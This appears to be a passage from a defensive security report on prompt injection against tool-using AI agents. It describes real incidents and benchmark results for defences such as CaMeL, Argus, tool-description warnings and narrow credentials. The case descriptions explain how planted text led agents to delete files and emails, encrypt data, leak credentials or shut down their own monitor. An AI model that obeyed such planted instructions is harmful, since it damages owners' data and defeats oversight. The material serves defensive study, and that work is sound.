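| Amazon Q | Used a leaked GitHub token to put a deletion order into an official release | No | The user's own rights over local files and cloud accounts | The order failed. Otherwise, only from backups that those accounts could not delete |
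| Git server | Planted text in something the agent reads, such as a README | Yes | The server account's right to write outside the project | A file hidden through git_init, yes. An overwritten file, only from a commit or backup |
| MarkItDown | Planted an internal address in a document | Yes, though Microsoft disagrees | The cloud machine's role | The owner can revoke stolen credentials but cannot recall copied data |
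| Database agents | Filed a ticket or uploaded a passport image | In one of TrendAI's three experiments | Access to data that the task did not need | Encrypted addresses, from a backup and the log. Leaked data, no |
| Operations agents | Sent failed requests or false error reports | Usually not | The right to change services, or the developer's command line | A stopped service, easily. The effects of an attacker's code, perhaps not |

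PocketOS also lost a database, but no outsider was involved. The case is a useful extra test of the safeguards because one that looks for planted text would have found none.

Nobody has tested the safeguards below against these incidents, so the verdicts are inferences from how each attack worked. "Yes" means the safeguard would have stopped the attack as its discoverers described it. "Partly" means it would have made the damage less likely or smaller.

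| Safeguard | Amazon Q | Git server | MarkItDown | Database agents | Operations agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Warnings in tool descriptions | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Planning before reading | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Operating-system enforcement | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Narrow credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
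| Human confirmation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The table leaves out a server's own checks on parameters, paths and addresses. These checks would have fixed the flaws in the Git server and MarkItDown, but they don't help when an outsider misuses a tool that works as designed.

### Stricter instructions and filters

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model more firmly whose instructions to follow. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five models, using 20 INFUSE attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time, about three times the rate on the full benchmark. When the researchers put the owner's task in brackets, told the model to follow only the bracketed text and repeated the reminder after every tool result, the success rate fell to 14.3%.

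Other ways of handling the text lowered the rate less. Putting labelled markers around outside content reduced it to 25.7%. Having the model first rewrite that content in neutral language reduced it to an average of 41.9%, but made two of the five models easier to hijack. Two filter models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, left the rate at about 44%.

With the stricter instructions, the share of the owner's tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, presumably because planted text distracted them less. It fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. These changes are rough because, for most of the models, the runs with and without the stricter instructions covered partly different tasks.

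Training can also help. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama models trained to keep instructions and data apart. In the same study, it cut the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger of two models and from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller. Owners who rent a commercial model cannot retrain it this way, so they have to rely on its maker.

None of this would have helped against the order planted in Amazon Q, because it would have appeared inside the brackets as the owner's request. Stricter instructions should work best when the planted text is an order plainly out of place, as in a README or a manuscript. They should work less well against a false diagnosis in a log, because a model that ignores every order in the log may still rely on a false explanation.

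### Warnings in tool descriptions

A tool's description can also include a warning. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 tool servers from the US vulnerability database and popular GitHub projects. In 43 of them (81%), outside input reached a sensitive operation, such as a command, a file path or a database query, without an adequate check. Developers took an average of 37 days to fix a flaw, and 4 of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable.

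The researchers also read the descriptions of 1,856 tools and found that only 7% mentioned any security restriction. Their software, SpellSmith, adds such restrictions without changing the server's code. It uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate what the tool could damage and which parameters an attacker might control. It then rewrites the description to warn of the likely flaw and list the kinds of call to refuse. For git_diff, the new description might warn that a version name must never begin with a hyphen. Before each call, SpellSmith also prompts the model to reconsider the request, the tool and the parameters.

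Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts:

| Setting | Successful attempts without the extra review | Successful attempts with the extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.7% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right flaw, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious in general. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate calls, but the tests contained only attacks, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The attackers typed their requests as users, so the results may not carry over to text planted in a document. They also may not carry over to models newer than GPT-4o.

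Warnings in tool descriptions would be most useful against the flaws in the Git server and MarkItDown, where the dangerous parameter looks odd. They could also have made the model question the multi-statement query in TrendAI's token experiment. They would help little against an agent that encrypts a column or installs an older version of a service, since both are normal uses of the tool. They do nothing when a stranger calls the server directly, as in the attack on mcp-atlassian, because no model reads the description.

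A developer who can edit the description can usually add the missing check instead, and the check works every time. SpellSmith makes more sense for someone who depends on an unmaintained server, such as Anthropic's archived PostgreSQL server.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, has one model turn the owner's request into a short program that calls the necessary tools, before any untrusted text comes in. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the tool results and extracts the values the program needs. Text planted in those results can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the program.

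In TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent, for example, the program would fetch each new ticket, get its priority from the second model and store it. A malicious ticket could still cause the second model to mark it as urgent, but the program would have no step that encrypts customers' addresses. In the Git server attack, a program for summarising a README would not need to call git_diff.

MarkItDown is harder to protect because an outsider can supply the address it fetches. If the publisher asks the agent to convert every link in a manuscript, the program will pass the metadata service's address to the converter like any other. The converted document would then contain the credentials, which would stay there unless a later step in the program sent the document to its author. The full CaMeL design can also apply rules about where data may go, and a suitable one could block the request.

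CaMeL would not have stopped the Amazon Q order, because the planning model would have received it as the request. CaMeL is also a poor fit for operations agents, which must read the logs before they can choose a repair. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *ClawGuard* about any open-ended agent that chooses its tool calls as it works.

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and other defences against adaptive attacks. Its software takes an existing benchmark of ordinary agent tasks, finds text that a third party could have written and plants an attack there. Another model revises the attack for up to twelve rounds in response to what the agent does. The table gives results for agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The AppWorld benchmark simulates a personal assistant, and Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line.

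| Defence | AppWorld: successful attacks | AppWorld: task score without attacks | Terminal-Bench: successful attacks | Terminal-Bench: task score without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| Owner's request repeated around each tool result | 20.8% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 68.9% |
| Markers around outside text | 25.0% | 80.4% | 37.8% | 77.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

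No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it made the agent much less useful and used about 2.3 times as many tokens. The perfect security score is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues explain, many of CaMeL's runs never reached the planted text. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules on tool calls, so the fixed plan was the only protection.

Nguyen and colleagues got a very different result when they tested a simplified, CaMeL-style version that kept only the rules on where commands could send data. It made no clear difference to attack success on any of five models. Their agent did everything through a single command-line tool, which makes it hard to tell harmful actions from ordinary ones by looking only at which tool was used. The model that judged the runs also counted an attack as successful if the agent partly obeyed it, so it may have counted some commands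 that the rules had blocked. Neither study shows how well a complete CaMeL system, with rules written for its job, would protect a company.

### Enforcement in the operating system

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Argus, a Linux safeguard that works at this point. It needs no changes to the agent or its model.

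Argus first records the owner's request. It accepts text that the owner typed or that came with the command that started the agent, but nothing from a web page or tool result. A language model then lists the files and network hosts that the request names and marks whether the agent may read, change or delete each file. Argus removes any permission to change or delete that the request's wording doesn't support.

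Argus then watches the agent and every process the agent starts. The agent may read and change anything in its working folder. Argus pauses any operation that would send data over the network, change a file outside that folder, delete a file that existed before the session or send a signal to an unrelated program. If the recorded permissions do not cover the operation, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the task requires it. After a refusal, Argus ends only the process responsible, and the agent can try another way to finish its task.

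Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models. They ran each attack scenario five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once, which is a strict standard.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless runs that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
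| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average fall was 28.6 percentage points. The result for GPT-5.1 slightly overstates Argus's effect, because the 38.9% rate with Argus includes 15 scenarios in which planted text told the agent to shut Argus down. Argus stopped all 15, but the 97.3% rate without Argus excludes them. Without those scenarios, the rate with Argus is 44.1%.

Argus did well against attacks that ran unusual commands, but much worse against those that resembled normal work. When attackers used ordinary files, searches or web pages, they still succeeded in 53% to 80% of the scenarios on every model except Opus 4.7.

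Argus lowered the completion rate for the owner's tasks by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Kashyap and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but the only delay they report is the 21.2 milliseconds Argus takes to attach to an agent. They do not report how long operations wait for a verdict, which matters because some verdicts require a call to another model.

Argus would probably have stopped the Git server from overwriting a file outside the project, even if the flaw had not been fixed. It would also have paused MarkItDown's request to the metadata service, provided the MarkItDown server was one of the agent's own processes. However, Microsoft recommends running MarkItDown in a container when using it with Claude Desktop, and a server in a container normally runs outside the group of processes that Argus watches.

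Argus has a larger gap in its coverage of remote systems. When an agent queries a database, Argus can detect the connection to a permitted host but not whether the query reads a table or drops it. The same applies to commands sent to a Kubernetes cluster or to PocketOS's hosting company. Argus could have caught the code that Tenet's fake error reports led agents to run, because it ran on developers' own machines. It would probably have treated the Amazon Q instruction as a genuine request, because the planted code gave it to the agent at start-up.

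Kashyap and colleagues also tried other defences on GPT-5.1. CaMeL let 45.2% of attacks through and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus completed 98.2%. A system instruction to ignore orders in tool results had almost no effect, leaving attack success at 96.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who held attack success to 14.3% with instructions alone, and of Wang and colleagues, whose attacks CaMeL stopped completely. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their reminder after every tool result and used other models, which may explain part of the difference. An owner cannot assume that a success rate from one benchmark will hold for a different agent.

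### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Narrow credentials would have helped in more of these cases than any other safeguard. AWS's leaked token could not have been used to tamper with Amazon Q if it had lacked permission to commit code. The Git server could not have overwritten private files if it had run under a user account confined to the project folder. The credentials stolen through MarkItDown would have given little access if the machine's role had few permissions. The database agents needed access to only a few tables and columns.

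How long a credential lasts matters less. MarkItDown's attacker could have fetched new credentials after the old ones expired, and at PocketOS a one-minute token would have been long enough. But expiry does help with forgotten credentials. If the PocketOS token had expired once Crane no longer needed it, the agent couldn't have used it.

MCP does little to encourage either kind of limit. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that authorisation is optional and that the protocol does not require tokens to expire. MCP also does not let a client and server exchange role-based permissions when they connect, which makes it hard to verify what either may do. In the NSA's example, a GitHub tool server received access to all of a user's repositories, which malicious or compromised tools could use to copy private material into a public repository.

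Narrow credentials can't block an attack that uses only the permissions the job requires, as with the publisher's drafts and finished layout, or restarting and stopping a service in Kubernetes. They also take work to set up, because someone has to predict what each task will require and create an account for it. If the account has too few rights, the agent fails partway through, and the quickest fix is to give it broader ones.

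### Confirmation and MCP's labels

Asking a person to approve each risky call would have done little in several of these cases. The code planted in Amazon Q approved every tool in advance. TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent ran on a schedule with nobody watching. An engineer who reads an operations agent's mistaken diagnosis may believe it too. An approval prompt could have worked at PocketOS, but only if the developer had noticed that the volume held the production database.

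Confirmations also burden users. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol write that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes (isolated environments) instead. ClawGuard, a system proposed by Zhao and colleagues, asks mainly at the start. It uses the owner's request to draw up a list of permitted tools, files and network destinations, which the owner confirms before the agent begins. It then checks each call automatically and asks again only when the list does not determine whether the call is allowed. In tests on five models, this cut the average success rate of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions from 37.9% to 10.5% on one benchmark. The approach suits a defined task such as converting a folder of manuscripts. It would save fewer questions for an agent that repairs faults, because nobody knows at the start which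 changes the repair will need.

Hosts can also use labels to decide when to ask. MCP lets a server attach four "hints" to a tool:

| Hint | What the server states about the tool | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | It changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
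| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults treat unlabelled tools as dangerous, so a host that follows them would ask the user about every unlabelled tool. Shi and colleagues found such labels on only 325 of their 1,856 tools. According to the Model Context Protocol post, hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, which is understandable because strict application would mean asking the user about most calls.

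The protocol does not ensure that a tool's labels are accurate. A malicious server can label a deletion tool as read-only, so the specification requires hosts to treat labels as unreliable unless they trust the server. A read-only label applied in good faith can also be wrong, as it would have been on the flawed git_diff. On MarkItDown's converter, the label would be accurate but would not show that the tool was safe.

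The same label also covers every call to a tool. A database tool that accepts any query can both read a table and drop it. If its developer labels it destructive, the owner has to approve every harmless query about book orders. If the developer labels it read-only, the host may let a deletion through. Splitting it into one tool for reading and another for making changes, each with its own database account, would make the labels useful because the database would then enforce the difference.

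Security-focused hosts therefore use the labels only to decide when to prompt the user for approval. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI works this way and relies on a sandbox for actual protection. As of July 2026, the charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on labels still listed the same four hints, along with six proposals for changes. One idea from the March post is a label for tools that bring in untrusted content. Once the agent had used such a tool, a host could require more approvals for the rest of the session.

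The host would have to withdraw a server's deletion tool itself after an agent has read a stranger's document. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that, under the July revision, a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next, so the server cannot withdraw the tool from a single agent session.

### What official guidance asks for

The consent requirement in the MCP specification is weaker than it sounds. The March 2025 version, in a copy kept by Glama (2025), states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But only key words in capitals are binding in an MCP specification, and this "must" is in lower case. The NSA also quotes the documentation as saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

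The NSA concludes that organisations must add their own controls beyond those the protocol suggests. They can implement most of its recommendations with ordinary security software, such as firewalls, proxies and sandboxes. The agency lists parameter injection among the problems already seen in real deployments, where attackers ran arbitrary commands through unchecked tool parameters. It also asks organisations to define trust boundaries and keep data and processing environments separate.

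The NSA tells organisations to choose maintained servers and subject them to their strictest code review. Following this advice would have ruled out the archived PostgreSQL server. The NSA also calls for logs that let an investigator trace a sequence of actions. Logs do not prevent a deletion, but they would help an owner find out which ticket caused it.

The NSA also suggests using MCP's list of reference implementations to find reliable projects, but Anthropic's flawed Git server was on that list. Projects listed there still need the code review.

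The NSA also warns that a server can gain new capabilities or access to more data after the user has approved it, often without another prompt. A converter that was harmless when its owner approved it may later do something quite different. Owners can prevent such changes on their own machines by keeping the server at a reviewed version, but this also delays security fixes, so someone has to keep reviewing new versions.

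### How far to rely on the model

One argument for model-level defences is that many harmful calls are valid. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to delete all read emails except those that were starred or marked as a priority. An unrelated email contained a false note about the mailbox data format, saying that one field no longer showed priority. The agent deleted the eleven threads it should have, plus two important ones.

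The agent had permission and instructions to delete email, so neither a sandbox nor an account limited to the owner's mailbox would have saved those two threads. A safeguard had to stop the agent from treating a stranger's email as an authority on which messages the user wanted to keep. Meta-SecAlign and CaMeL resisted this attack, but markers around outside text and repeated reminders of the task failed to stop it.

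The choice of model can also matter more than the safeguards around it. In Kashyap and colleagues' main results, 8.1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 without Argus. Attacks succeeded more often against each of the other three models, even with Argus running.

The same data can be used to argue for relying only on limits outside the model. The 8.1% excludes the 15 scenarios in which planted text told the agent to shut down its monitor. Without Argus, Opus 4.7 obeyed at least once in each. A model can therefore resist most attacks and still have a weakness that its owner discovers only when someone exploits it. Attackers can also keep looking for such weaknesses. Several defences with almost no reported successful attacks on an older benchmark performed much worse when Wang and colleagues let the attacks adapt.

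A permission applies however an attacker words a request. The publisher can test it by logging in with the agent's database account, trying to delete a table and checking that the attempt fails. No comparable test exists for a model, because a model that refuses a request may still comply when the wording changes. This is a strong reason to put the limit outside the model wherever a mistake would be permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a database or the backups.

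Limits outside the model cannot stop every attack unless the owner also gives up some of the agent's functions. A mailbox agent that may never delete anything is safe from this attack but cannot clear out a mailbox. Argus also depends on a model, since it sends its hardest decisions to GPT-4.1 mini. When a call is permitted and its effects can be undone, the model's judgement is often the only protection at the time of the call. If the mail service kept deleted messages in a folder for a month and the agent could not empty it, the user could restore the two deleted threads in a few minutes.
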